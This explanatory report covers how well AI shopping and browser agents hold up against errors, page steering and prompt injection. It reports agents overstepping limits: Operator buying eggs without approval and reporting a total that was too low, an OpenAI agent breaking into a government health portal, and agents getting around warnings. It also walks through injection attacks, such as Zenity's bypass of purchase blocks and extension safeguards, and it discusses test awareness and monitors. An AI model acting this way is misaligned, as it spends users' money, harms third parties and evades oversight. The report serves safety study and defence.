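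A hundred prompts is a small sample. If each error came from a different prompt, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 8 to 21 percent for the overall error rate and about 2 to 11 percent for the rate of more serious errors. At a rate of five serious errors per 100 tasks, someone who gives the agent 20 tasks has a 64 percent chance of at least one serious error.

Users never had this version of Operator. The released version asked them to confirm certain actions before it took them, and OpenAI says these confirmations were the main reason the risk from mistakes fell by about 90 percent. OpenAI has also long since replaced the underlying model. The test is still useful because its prompts imitate ordinary errands. OpenAI's later tests use scenarios meant to go wrong, so their percentages are much harder to relate to everyday use.

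### The $31 eggs

In Fowler's other story, a mistake got past the finished product's safeguards. He asked Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI, dates the incident to 7 February 2025, about two weeks after Operator's launch.

Operator needed to sign in to grocery delivery services to compare their prices, and Fowler supplied the logins without considering that his credit cards were saved in those accounts. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler replied that it could add more eggs to see the final price. Operator moved on to Instacart, and Fowler walked away from the computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

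The Washington Post itemizes the bill. The eggs cost $13.19, and Operator added a $3 tip and a $3 priority fee. Delivery was $7.99, service fees were $4 and the bag was 25 cents, for a total of $31.43. Four cartons from Mercato would have met the minimum order for $23.96 before fees. Operator did turn down an Instacart membership.

Operator overstepped by buying the eggs, since Fowler had asked for a search. His request was slightly ambiguous, because a person might say "find me some eggs I can have delivered" and hope that eggs will arrive, and Fowler had given an address and allowed Operator to fill a basket on another site. But Operator was supposed to stop and ask before making a purchase, and that safeguard should have resolved any doubt about what he meant. Operator also seems to have overlooked the word "cheapest".

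After the purchase, Operator listed the order in its window and gave the total as $19.68, which was $11.75 too low. Fowler thinks the checkout screen probably obscured some of the fees. He was away from the screen when the card company's alert reached him.

OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests Fowler's case was not the only one. It promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations in which the agent should ask the user. The case shows that the purchase safeguard could fail on an ordinary request about the price of eggs, though one newspaper column can't establish how often this happened.

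### Unintended outcomes with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's more recent evidence comes from an evaluation of agents in simulated workplaces, with realistic applications for messaging, email, web browsing, project management and sales. OpenAI deliberately made the scenarios difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar resources and complicated permissions. For example, an agent might have to send a contract to one of two clients with nearly the same name. Every task has a safe way to complete it.

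OpenAI counts a run as a failure if it ends in what the company calls a misaligned outcome. These outcomes include making an unauthorized transaction, sending private data to someone who should not have it (exfiltration), messaging an outsider without the user's authorization, taking a destructive action such as deleting data, disrupting a service, weakening security and getting around a restriction.

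OpenAI has published two sets of results, and they don't match. Its launch announcement for Astra gives a failure rate of 22.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, and 2.4 percent for Astra. With Auto-Review, a second model that checks some of the agent's proposed actions and blocks those it judges unsafe, the rates fall to 4.3 percent for Sol and 1.8 percent for Astra. When it blocks an action, the agent receives a message telling it not to try anything substantially similar.

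The Astra system card describes the evaluation in more detail but gives different figures, 18.8 percent for Sol and 3.4 percent for Astra. For the card's second measurement, OpenAI gave the agent a confirmation policy instead of Auto-Review. The policy, which is the default for users, consists of written instructions on when to stop and get the user's approval.

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
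|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Security weakening | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
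| Circumventing restrictions | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The test setup may explain the mismatch. For the launch comparison, which included Anthropic's models, OpenAI used generic software without the protections of its own products. It notes that error rates can differ in the more complex production setup. Anyone who quotes the 2.4 percent figure should attribute it to the launch comparison, because the card gives 3.4 percent for Astra without the policy.

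Astra failed much less often than Sol in both sets of figures, but safeguards narrowed the gap. Without them, Sol failed about nine times as often as Astra in the launch figures and five and a half times as often in the card. The ratio fell to 2.4 with Auto-Review and 2.7 with the confirmation policy. Users get these protections by default, so the smaller ratios are closer to what they would notice.

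Auto-Review removed about four-fifths of Sol's failures but only a quarter of Astra's. One possible reason is that Astra had already stopped making the mistakes a reviewer easily recognizes, so the remaining failures are harder for either model to detect. The fall in Astra's failure rate from 2.4 to 1.8 percent could also be partly chance, and OpenAI gives no margin of error for these rates.

The remaining failures are often hard to undo. With the confirmation policy in place, Astra destroyed nothing in these tests, but it disclosed private data or made an unauthorized transaction in more than 4 percent of the relevant scenarios. OpenAI must be dividing by a smaller number of scenarios for each category, since a single category's rate can exceed the overall rate. Disclosures are harder to reverse than purchases, which a shop may refund, and the policy did little to prevent them. It cut Sol's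 unauthorized transactions by about 80 percent but its data exfiltration by less than 40 percent, and it did not reduce Astra's data exfiltration at all.

OpenAI later tested dots, its always-on agents, on a harder version of the same evaluation, using the scenarios most likely to go wrong. It reported severe misalignment in 0.84 percent of runs, slightly less than when Astra ran in the company's Codex software. The dots had their own confirmation policy, and their software gave it higher priority among the agent's instructions than Codex did. The 0.84 percent counts only severe outcomes, so it doesn't show that dots are safer than the 3.0 percent in the table suggests.

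### How far OpenAI's own tests go

A test like this is good for comparing models. If Sol and Astra face the same scenarios under the same conditions and one fails five times as often, the difference probably reflects the models. The OpenAI announcement also lists 9.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 11.5 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 18.3 percent for Claude Fable 5. This comparison with competitors is weaker because OpenAI chose the scenarios, defined failure and trained Astra to take care over exactly this kind of action. It also ran all the models without the full protections of their products.

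The rates are a poor guide to how often an agent makes mistakes in ordinary use, because OpenAI selected the tasks to provoke misbehavior. OpenAI also simulated 54,218 coding tasks based on its employees' real work and used a monitoring model to detect severe misbehavior, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times, or 0.06 and 0.13 percent of tasks. These figures don't carry over to web shopping either, because they cover only coding tasks inside one company and leave out lesser errors.

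A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. In the coding simulation, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of runs, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded runs where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had 57 percent fewer severe flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, though a model can presumably notice a test without writing it down. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of awareness in 50.6 percent of Astra's samples at the highest reasoning effort. It concluded that the low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

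Outside testers can also find failures that a developer's scenarios miss. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra never attacked a planted target outside its assignment, whereas Sol did so in about half of the runs. The UK government's AI Security Institute then gave Astra difficult simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise, such as attacking open-source software projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. All of this took place in simulation, and Astra often considered in its reasoning that it might be in one. Hacking exercises also differ greatly from everyday tasks such as online shopping. But the drop in violations when the limit was written down fits the permissive reading of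 instructions that OpenAI observed in coding.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website while looking for statistics. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) calls it possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

An OpenAI agent was assigned to research public medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian Eastern time on 19 June, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up aggregate figures on Australia's public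 health insurance. An earlier Information Age article, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, gives the date as 18 June, which was the date in the United States at the time.

Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the agent hacked the portal after it could not get certain information by the normal route. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server, which it then read back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. The company said in a public statement that the information included aggregate health statistics and internal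 file names.

Ministers called the impact relatively minor. They also described the agent's visits to three other websites, including the Institute's, as entirely normal and said the agent had accessed only public information. This is hard to reconcile with the later account that the agent tried to get non-public data from the Institute, unless "normal" refers to what it obtained rather than what it attempted.

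Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the Medicare break-in at the time. After OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and its security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August, 54 days after the break-in. Information Age reports that OpenAI waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia on 10 September, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the incident nine days after the email, and he announced it on 24 September. He criticized OpenAI's delay, and according to Cyprus Mail, the government's investigation will also examine why government systems failed to detect the intrusion.

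Most of the public evidence suggests that this was not a consumer browser agent. Information Age describes an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models, and OpenAI found the incident while reviewing training and evaluation runs. It is also unclear from the public record whether the agent clicked and filled in forms in a browser or used code to send requests to the server. The case therefore can't be counted as a failure of Operator, ChatGPT's Chrome extension or dots, or used to estimate how often any of them fails.

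The Medicare portal case still counts as a mistake in this section's sense, because OpenAI stated that its models "took actions we did not intend" and nothing in the published accounts suggests that an outsider steered the agent. Operator also overstepped when it bought Fowler's eggs, but there the missing permission was that of the user, whose money it spent without his approval. The research agent went past a limit set by the website's owner, who had no part in assigning the task and no confirmation prompt to answer.

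OpenAI tested how Astra responds to warnings, including access-denied errors, in an evaluation that resembles this case but has lower stakes. OpenAI reports that, at the highest reasoning effort, Sol looked for a way around the warning in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. The company built the test after it had finished training Astra, so Astra could not have been trained on it. It ran the test without the product safeguards that might have blocked some of these attempts.

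## How page design steers what an agent chooses

A shop can change what an agent buys without giving it instructions. It can list one product first in the results, add a badge to it, preselect an optional extra, or reveal a fee only at checkout. Steering is the effect of such layout, defaults, badges or wording on what the agent buys or agrees to. The shop may have designed the page for human customers years before any agent visited it.

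Suppose the user asks for headphones under $100 and the agent orders an $89 pair with an $18 warranty, which breaks the limit. This could happen in three ways. It is a mistake if the shop offers the warranty in a plain question with two equal buttons and the agent clicks the wrong one. It is steering if the shop has ticked the warranty box in advance and put the charge in small type, and the agent leaves it ticked. It is prompt injection if someone has planted a review that tells AI agents to add the warranty and the agent obeys.

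A receipt looks the same whether the page steered the agent or the agent made its own mistake. Testing the agent on a neutral page separates the two causes, because only its own mistakes remain. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine mock marketplaces, each in two versions with the same products, prices and requests. One version used eight common sales techniques, such as sponsored placement and fees revealed late, to favor products other than the best one for the user. They measured steering as the difference between the two versions in how often agents bought the best product. Across five model families and 52 tasks, agents bought it in 78.6 percent of runs on the neutral pages and 17.3 percent on the others. Agents therefore failed in 21.4 percent of runs without steering, and steering raised the failure rate by another 61.3 percentage points.

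### A description written for AI shoppers

A product description aimed at AI agents is harder to classify. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock shop with eight products in two rows of four. They gave a language model one product's features and its competitors' sales shares, and asked it to rewrite the description to appeal to the buying agent without inventing features. They then compared 200 purchases before the rewrite with 200 after it. Market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no statistically significant difference, but one raised a phone case's share by 23.6 points.

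A product description written for AI agents is still steering if it offers reasons to choose the product, because the agent can weigh them against what the user asked for. It becomes an injection if the seller adds a line telling agents to disregard the user's criteria. A command alone doesn't make it an injection, since ordinary advertisements often tell people to buy now. A fake award is a lie about the product, but it also counts as steering because an agent misled by it is still trying to find what its user wants.

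The distinction between persuasion and planted instructions matters because a model can resist one and be vulnerable to the other. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents exchange messages with businesses' agents. Some businesses' descriptions contained fake credentials, false claims of popularity or scare stories about competitors, and others contained planted instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash largely resisted the persuasion but was somewhat vulnerable to the more forceful instructions when choosing restaurants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly everything, while planted instructions often diverted all of GPT-4o's payments.

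### Position, badges and price

In their main experiment, Allouah and colleagues took real Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. For each category they generated 500 versions of the results page, shuffling the products and randomly changing badges, prices, ratings and review counts. The agent had to pick something suitable for a typical person. Because the changes were random, the researchers could separate the effect of a product's position from its quality.

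In a standard model of consumer choice fitted to the agents' selections, each product gets a score, and the chance of choosing it is proportional to *e* raised to that score. With Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge added 1.06 to the score, which multiplies the odds of selection by about 2.9. If the agent would otherwise choose a product 10 percent of the time, the badge raises that to 24.3 percent. The same badge raises 10 percent to 19.9 percent with GPT-4.1 and to 42.6 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label lowered the 10 percent to between 7.9 and 8.9 percent.

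All three models preferred the top row, but they favored different columns: GPT-4.1 the first, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The effect persisted when they received the products as a plain text list, so it doesn't come from how they see the page. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a seller can suddenly lose sales when a model is updated.

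The fitted scores can also be used to express each advantage as a price difference. With Claude Sonnet 4, a 1 percent price increase lowers a product's score by about 0.016, so the badge offsets a price increase of *e*^(1.06/1.623) − 1, or 92 percent. By this calculation, the headphones would sell as well at $171 with the badge as at $89 without it. This is probably an extrapolation, because the researchers kept their price changes small enough not to transform the market.

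Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how large a price increase sales talk can offset. They showed agents two pairs of headphones or two coffee machines matched on price, rating and specifications, added one sentence of sales talk to one of them, and raised its price until the agents chose it only half the time. They ran 113,472 trials on seven models, mainly GPT-4o. Six kinds of sales talk each won at least 95 percent of choices at equal prices, but the price increases needed to offset them ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent, or about $1.40 to $19 on an $89 pair of headphones.

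These premiums are far below 92 percent. In Buecheler and colleagues' test, a cheaper matching product sits right beside the promoted one, which gives the agent an obvious reason to switch. Allouah and colleagues' agents compared eight different products, and the badge came from the shop rather than the seller. Some of the sales talk carries information, since a product that 10,000 people bought may well be better than an unknown one. But saying that nine in ten buyers keep the product earned one of the largest premiums over saying that one in ten returns it, although the two statements give the same information.

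### Stopping at the first acceptable offer

Position matters partly because agents stop looking early. In Bansal and colleagues' market, customers' agents accepted the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and almost never chose the third. The researchers put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, so a business in such a market would gain more from responding faster than from improving its product. The order of the search results hardly affected the stronger models. These agents exchanged messages rather than clicking through pages, so the figures don't apply directly to a browser agent on a shopping site.

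Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in browser agents. They moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top of the results and changed nothing else. Before the move, the agents opened the product's page in 45 of 60 runs but never bought it. After the move, they opened the page in all 60 runs and bought the product in 48. Better visibility alone can't explain the increase in purchases, because the agents had opened the page in most of the earlier runs and still rejected the product.

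The researchers also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, at its low reasoning setting, with one sales technique switched on at a time. On the neutral pages it always bought the best product. Sponsored placement cut its success rate to 63.3 percent, biased ranking to 75.0 percent and late disclosure of the full price to 83.3 percent. Each of the other five techniques, including scarcity messages and trust badges, lowered it by 10 percentage points or less. This fits Allouah and colleagues' finding that agents mark a product down for a sponsored label, but the position the seller buys with it can more than make up for that.

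### Deceptive interface patterns

Dark patterns are designs that go beyond favorable placement and exploit inattention or confusion. Examples include a warranty that the shop adds to the basket without asking, a countdown that creates false urgency, and a cookie notice that hides the "reject" button behind several clicks.

Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, built four websites with 14 dark patterns that they could switch on and off. They tested six agents, all running on GPT-4o, in 88 combinations of task and pattern, three times each. With one pattern active, the agents fell for it 41 percent of the time on average, ranging from 12.1 percent for Agent-E to 72.3 percent for Skyvern.

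The agents that completed the most tasks were also the easiest to trick. Skyvern and Browser Use clicked through anything that blocked the task, including offers they should have declined. Many of the weaker agents avoided being tricked only because they got stuck on a pop-up or never reached the checkout page that contained the deceptive design. In 67.2 percent of its runs, WebArena's agent both avoided the deceptive design and failed the task. An agent that is rarely tricked therefore hasn't shown good judgment unless it also completes its tasks.

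In a small follow-up, step-by-step instructions for avoiding a particular pattern reduced the agents' susceptibility by about a third, to 43 percent. Users could rarely give such instructions, because they would have to know the trick in advance.

### The comparison with people

People fall for these designs too, which is why companies use them, so an agent that did no worse than its user would add little new risk. Ersoy and colleagues cite a 2024 review by the US Federal Trade Commission and foreign consumer agencies, which found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76 percent of the websites and apps it examined.

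Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, tested deceptive design patterns by giving the same tasks to agents and to 200 experienced web users, who did not know that the study was about deception. The test has 600 tasks on generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones, and every pattern can be avoided. On the generated sites, the patterns worked on people 31 percent of the time and on agents between 59.6 and 78.5 percent. On the copies of real sites, they worked on people 33.4 percent of the time and on agents between 55.0 and 71.4 percent. The agents completed almost every task on the generated sites when the patterns were removed, so the sites were not too hard for them.

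The gap depends heavily on the type of pattern. The table gives the share of attempts in which each type worked on the generated sites.

| Type of pattern | People | GPT-5 | o3 in Browser Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking (extras or fees added quietly) | 54.5% | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| Urgency | 22.7% | 76.8% | 50.0% |
| Misdirection | 23.3% | 50.9% | 56.3% |
| Social proof (claims of popularity) | 17.7% | 88.6% | 60.0% |
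| Obstruction | 44.0% | 95.9% | 85.7% |
| Forced action (unwanted steps made to look required) | 33.8% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| All patterns | 31.0% | 70.8% | 59.6% |

Agents and people are about equally likely to miss a warranty that the shop has added to the basket without asking. The difference is clearest with claims that a product is popular, which sway agents more, perhaps because people have seen thousands of such claims and learned to ignore them. So agents are about as vulnerable as people to some tricks and more vulnerable to others, at least with 2025 models. Study participants may also pay less attention than they would when spending their own money, in which case the real gap is larger.

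Scale is another difference. A trick that works on one human shopper may fail on the next, but millions of users may rely on the same few models, and a seller can test a page against those models privately until the trick works.

### Whether stronger models resist better

Cuvin and colleagues concluded that greater capability makes models easier to steer. The share of tasks in which the pattern worked rose from 38.5 to 73.7 percent between the smallest and largest versions of Qwen-2.5-VL, an open model. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash more room to reason raised the share from 37.6 to 71.2 percent. In one example, the model had to buy the best air fryer, and a pop-up promoted a particular one. With little reasoning, the model dismissed the pop-up as marketing and bought a different air fryer, while with more reasoning it closed the pop-up but later treated it as a sign that the product was worthwhile.

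*CAVEAT*, by contrast, found that later GPT models chose better products. On its general shopping site with the sales techniques switched on, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 almost never bought the best product at low reasoning effort, while GPT-5.5 bought it 11.7 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51.7 percent. More reasoning raised Sol's rate to 90.0 percent. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents on manipulative platforms, also reports that larger models were more faithful to their users.

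Part of the conflict comes from the scoring. In *DECEPTICON*, an agent that gets lost before it reaches the trap counts as having avoided it. The smallest Qwen model completed only 11.7 percent of its tasks, so in about half or more of its runs it neither finished nor fell for the pattern. Larger models had more opportunities to be fooled. In *CAVEAT*, an agent that gets lost fails, which makes weak models look bad. The fairest comparison is between models that can all do the task on a clean page. Even *DECEPTICON* shows a small improvement among those models, from 78.5 percent for GPT-4o to 70.8 percent for GPT-5. Together with the 2026 results, this suggests that newer models resist steering better, although the air fryer example shows that extra reasoning can backfire.

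The improvement has limits. Li and colleagues also tested Sol, at high reasoning effort, in a shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. It bought the best product in 90 percent of runs on the neutral version but in none of the 50 runs on the steered version, where it always stopped on the first page and bought something that met the user's basic requirements. Few people would read 88 pages either, but an agent could do so without getting bored. A user who approved the final order would see an acceptable product at an acceptable price, with no sign of the better one further down the results.

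Li and colleagues then required the agent to write down the user's objective before browsing and to check its decision against that objective before buying. Sol's success rate in the large shop rose from zero to 80 percent. With the same procedure, Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, had a success rate of only 4.2 percent on the ordinary shopping tasks. Further training on examples of the procedure raised that to 22.9 percent.

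## Prompt injection: instructions planted in web content

A seller who pays for the top slot still needs the agent to prefer the product on its user's behalf. In prompt injection, planted text or an image causes the agent to follow someone other than its user. This section is about indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker leaves instructions where the agent will find them and the victim is a user who asked for something harmless. In direct prompt injection, a user types instructions meant to override the developer's rules.

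### Why planted text can work

The attack is possible because the model receives the user's request and the web pages as one sequence of text, and only its training enables it to distinguish them. George Chalhoub of University College London says that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

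Developers can't solve prompt injection by training an agent to ignore every instruction on a page, because many web pages contain instructions the agent should follow. A checkout form tells visitors to enter a postcode, and a job advertisement tells applicants which documents to attach. A user may also ask the agent to do whatever their landlord's latest email asks. The agent therefore has to judge case by case whether an instruction serves the user's request.

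Vague requests make that judgment harder. If the user asked for a summary of unread mail, an instruction to forward tax documents clearly falls outside the task. This is less clear if the user told the agent to read the mail and "take whatever action is needed", the kind of request OpenAI advises against.

### The resignation email

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on Atlas, a browser the company has since withdrawn. An email to the user contains planted instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The email has no effect until the user gives the agent an unrelated job, writing an out-of-office message, and the agent opens the email while working on it. It treats the planted instructions as legitimate, sends the resignation letter, and never writes the message the user wanted.

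The attacker needs only the user's email address, not a password or a flaw in the mail service, and the user doesn't have to open the message. Because the agent works in a signed-in session, the mail service handles the letter like any other email from the user. OpenAI says it designed its agents to ask before certain actions, such as sending an email, but it doesn't mention the agent asking in its account of the attack.

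OpenAI's own attack software found the exploit during testing, and no real employee lost a job this way. The company then used the exploit to train the agent further.

### Who can plant instructions

OpenAI lists emails and attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and arbitrary web pages as places where an agent may encounter planted instructions. Anyone who knows the user's address can send an email or an invitation. An attacker needs at most an account to post a comment or product review, even on a site whose owner is honest. An attacker who uses their own page has to get the agent to visit it, for instance through a link in a comment.

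Limiting an agent to websites it has permission to use does little to prevent prompt injection, because the permission also covers anything strangers have written there. Attackers also don't have to choose a victim. Anthropic points out in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) that a single set of instructions in a public page or shared document can compromise any agent that processes it.

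Depending on its abilities, a compromised agent could forward a sensitive email, send money, or edit and delete files in online storage. Anthropic considers prompt injection especially dangerous when an agent can both read private data and act on the user's behalf.

Researchers found such weaknesses soon after the first AI browsers appeared. Nolan reports that several researchers manipulated OpenAI's Atlas after its launch in October 2025, in some cases with a few words hidden in a Google Doc. The browser company Brave had already disclosed a flaw in Perplexity's Comet, and it warned that all AI-powered browsers were vulnerable to indirect prompt injection. Brave competes with both products, but OpenAI doesn't dispute that AI browsers are vulnerable to these attacks.

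### Zenity's demonstrations

Zenity, an AI security company, attacked Atlas and Claude in Chrome and reported the results to their makers in late 2025 and early 2026. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes the demonstrations. "Zero-click" means the victim doesn't have to click on anything malicious, because an ordinary request to the agent is enough to trigger the attack.

Both attacks on Atlas started from a single comment on the social network X. In one, the user asked the agent to sign them up for a newsletter mentioned in a post. The comment diverted the agent to a page that Zenity controlled. From there, the agent went to WhatsApp's website, where the user was signed in. It read the contact list and sent a phishing message to every contact.

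In the other attack, the agent went to Amazon, put items in the basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI had blocked Atlas from clicking the final purchase button, so the agent asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order. The restriction covered one way to buy, and Amazon had since added another. A confirmation tied to a particular button could be bypassed in the same way.

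Zenity's researchers attacked Claude in Chrome through an email containing instructions that a person could not see. When the user asked Claude to summarize recent emails, the extension followed those instructions. Its safeguards should have stopped it from running an attacker's code, but Zenity found a way around them. The researchers copied the inbox to their own server and shared every file in the user's Google Drive with an account they controlled. They also took over accounts on Slack and X by having the agent pass on the verification codes those services emailed to the user.

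OpenAI acknowledged the report it received in January 2026. According to SecurityWeek, there is no easy patch, because the attack depends on an agentic browser's basic function of reading web content and acting on it across signed-in sites. Anthropic classified Zenity's reports as "informative", a label that bug-reporting programs generally use for findings that don't need an immediate fix. SecurityWeek described the weaknesses as unpatched when it published its article.

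Zenity sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial reason to publicize them. SecurityWeek doesn't report how often the attacks worked, and the researchers disclosed them before Anthropic released Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Atlas has closed, but ChatGPT's Chrome extension has the same combination of abilities that the Atlas attacks relied on. Whether the extension's current model would follow the same comment depends largely on its training.

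### Training against an automated attacker

In adversarial training, a developer attacks its own model and then trains it to resist the attacks that worked. People did much of the attacking at first. OpenAI now also uses a language model that it trained with reinforcement learning to write injections.

According to OpenAI, the attacker proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on a task where it encounters the injection. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection and repeats the process several times before finalizing it.

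The record matters because attacks rarely succeed, and only after many steps. An attack meant to produce a bank transfer may need dozens of correct steps, and an attacker who learned only that it failed wouldn't know which step went wrong. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's full reasoning to outsiders, so its own attacker has information that a criminal lacks. The company says its attacker has steered agents through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps and has found strategies that neither its human testers nor outside reports had described.

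OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks it fails to resist. In December 2025, after the attacker found a new class of injection, OpenAI gave all Atlas users a model trained this way. It also uses the attacks to improve the safeguards around the model.

This method teaches a model to resist only the attacks its developer found and any others that training generalizes to. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security told Nolan that automated attack-hunting can catch obvious failures but doesn't "change the underlying dynamic", because it doesn't settle whose instructions the system should follow.

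Training made OpenAI's Operator less susceptible to prompt injection but did not eliminate the problem. In January 2025, OpenAI tested it on 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions of the model. Without safeguards, it was susceptible in 62 percent of them. Written instructions to be careful reduced this to 47 percent, and the trained model that OpenAI released was susceptible in 23 percent. Staff reviewed the remaining failures by hand and considered only one truly concerning. That May, OpenAI reported that the version built on o3 was susceptible in 20 percent. Each scenario accounts for about three percentage points, so the drop from 23 to 20 percent could reflect a single scenario.

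These percentages don't estimate how often Operator would have obeyed a random injection. OpenAI picked the scenarios because older models had failed them, which raises the rate, but nobody invented new attacks against the finished product during the test, which lowers it.

### Screen monitors and false stops

A monitor is a separate system that checks what the agent reads for injections. Operator's monitor examined the screen and paused the agent if it detected something suspicious. In May 2025, OpenAI called the monitor the primary layer of defense, ahead of the model's own resistance to injections.

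The monitor caught all but one of 77 injection attempts from OpenAI's testing sessions, or 99 percent. The one it missed was a borderline case that Operator didn't fall for. The monitor had caught only 79 percent before one session turned up new attacks and OpenAI updated it, which took a day. The 99 percent may partly reflect attacks that OpenAI had already used to adjust the monitor.

A monitor can also stop the agent for no reason. Operator's flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. If the flags are independent, the chance of at least one false stop in a task of 50 screens is

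1 − (1 − 46/13,704)^50 ≈ 0.15,

or about 15 percent. For a 100-screen task it is about 29 percent. In practice, the flags probably aren't independent, because a page that looks suspicious once will look suspicious again after the agent scrolls. In that case fewer tasks suffer a false stop, but an unlucky task suffers several. To someone who left an agent running overnight, even one is enough to find the work unfinished in the morning.

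Most of the monitor's warnings would also be false if attacks were rare. Suppose one screen in 10,000 contains an injection. The monitor would flag that screen and about 34 harmless ones, so only about 3 percent of its warnings would be correct. OpenAI reported that 90 percent of warnings were correct, but that was on a test set where attacks were common. A user who has dismissed 30 false warnings may well dismiss a correct one too.

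Anthropic detects prompt injections with probes, small classifiers trained on the model's internal representations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes text. The probes check incoming content before the model acts on it. In some products, Anthropic also offers auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks actions that look dangerous before they run, so an attacker has to get past both checks.

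### GPT-6 Astra and Gray Swan

An attack success rate can be calculated per attempt or per scenario. If an attacker makes ten attempts in each of 100 scenarios and succeeds once in each scenario, the rate is 10 percent per attempt and 100 percent per scenario. Developers report both kinds, and some also report the share of attacks the model resisted.

OpenAI reports that in its internal test, GPT-6 Astra resisted indirect injections in 99.79 percent of queries, compared with 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A query is one call to the model under attack. The failure rate fell about 18-fold, from 3.77 to 0.21 percent.

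The attacks in this test came from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, and OpenAI used the same approach to train Astra. A model should do well against the type of attacker it trained with. For its tests of direct misuse, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training, but it doesn't describe doing this for the injection test.

The commentator thezvi also criticizes OpenAI's injection scores in *GPT 5.5*, objecting that the company didn't explain what an earlier test measured and that GPT-5.4's score of 99.8 percent was too high for a realistic test. GPT-5.5 scored 96.3 percent on the same test. In the Astra card, OpenAI says it has retired two older injection tests because recent models do too well on them.

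An outside test shows a smaller improvement, roughly threefold. Gray Swan, a security company, collects injections from public contests in which people attack frontier models. Using 1,810 of these attacks, it estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once in 8.5 percent of scenarios against Astra and 27.0 percent against Sol. The scenarios cover coding, tool use and computer use rather than browsing alone, and Gray Swan tested Astra with its safeguards on.

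OpenAI also tested a less familiar entry point, a simulated message board filled with instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Each model was given a browsing task and could find the board but couldn't reach the internet. Sol engaged with the board in 84 percent of runs and followed the instructions in 52 percent. Astra engaged with it in 27 percent and never followed them. OpenAI had revised the setup repeatedly to provoke this behavior, so Sol's rate is probably far higher than in normal use.

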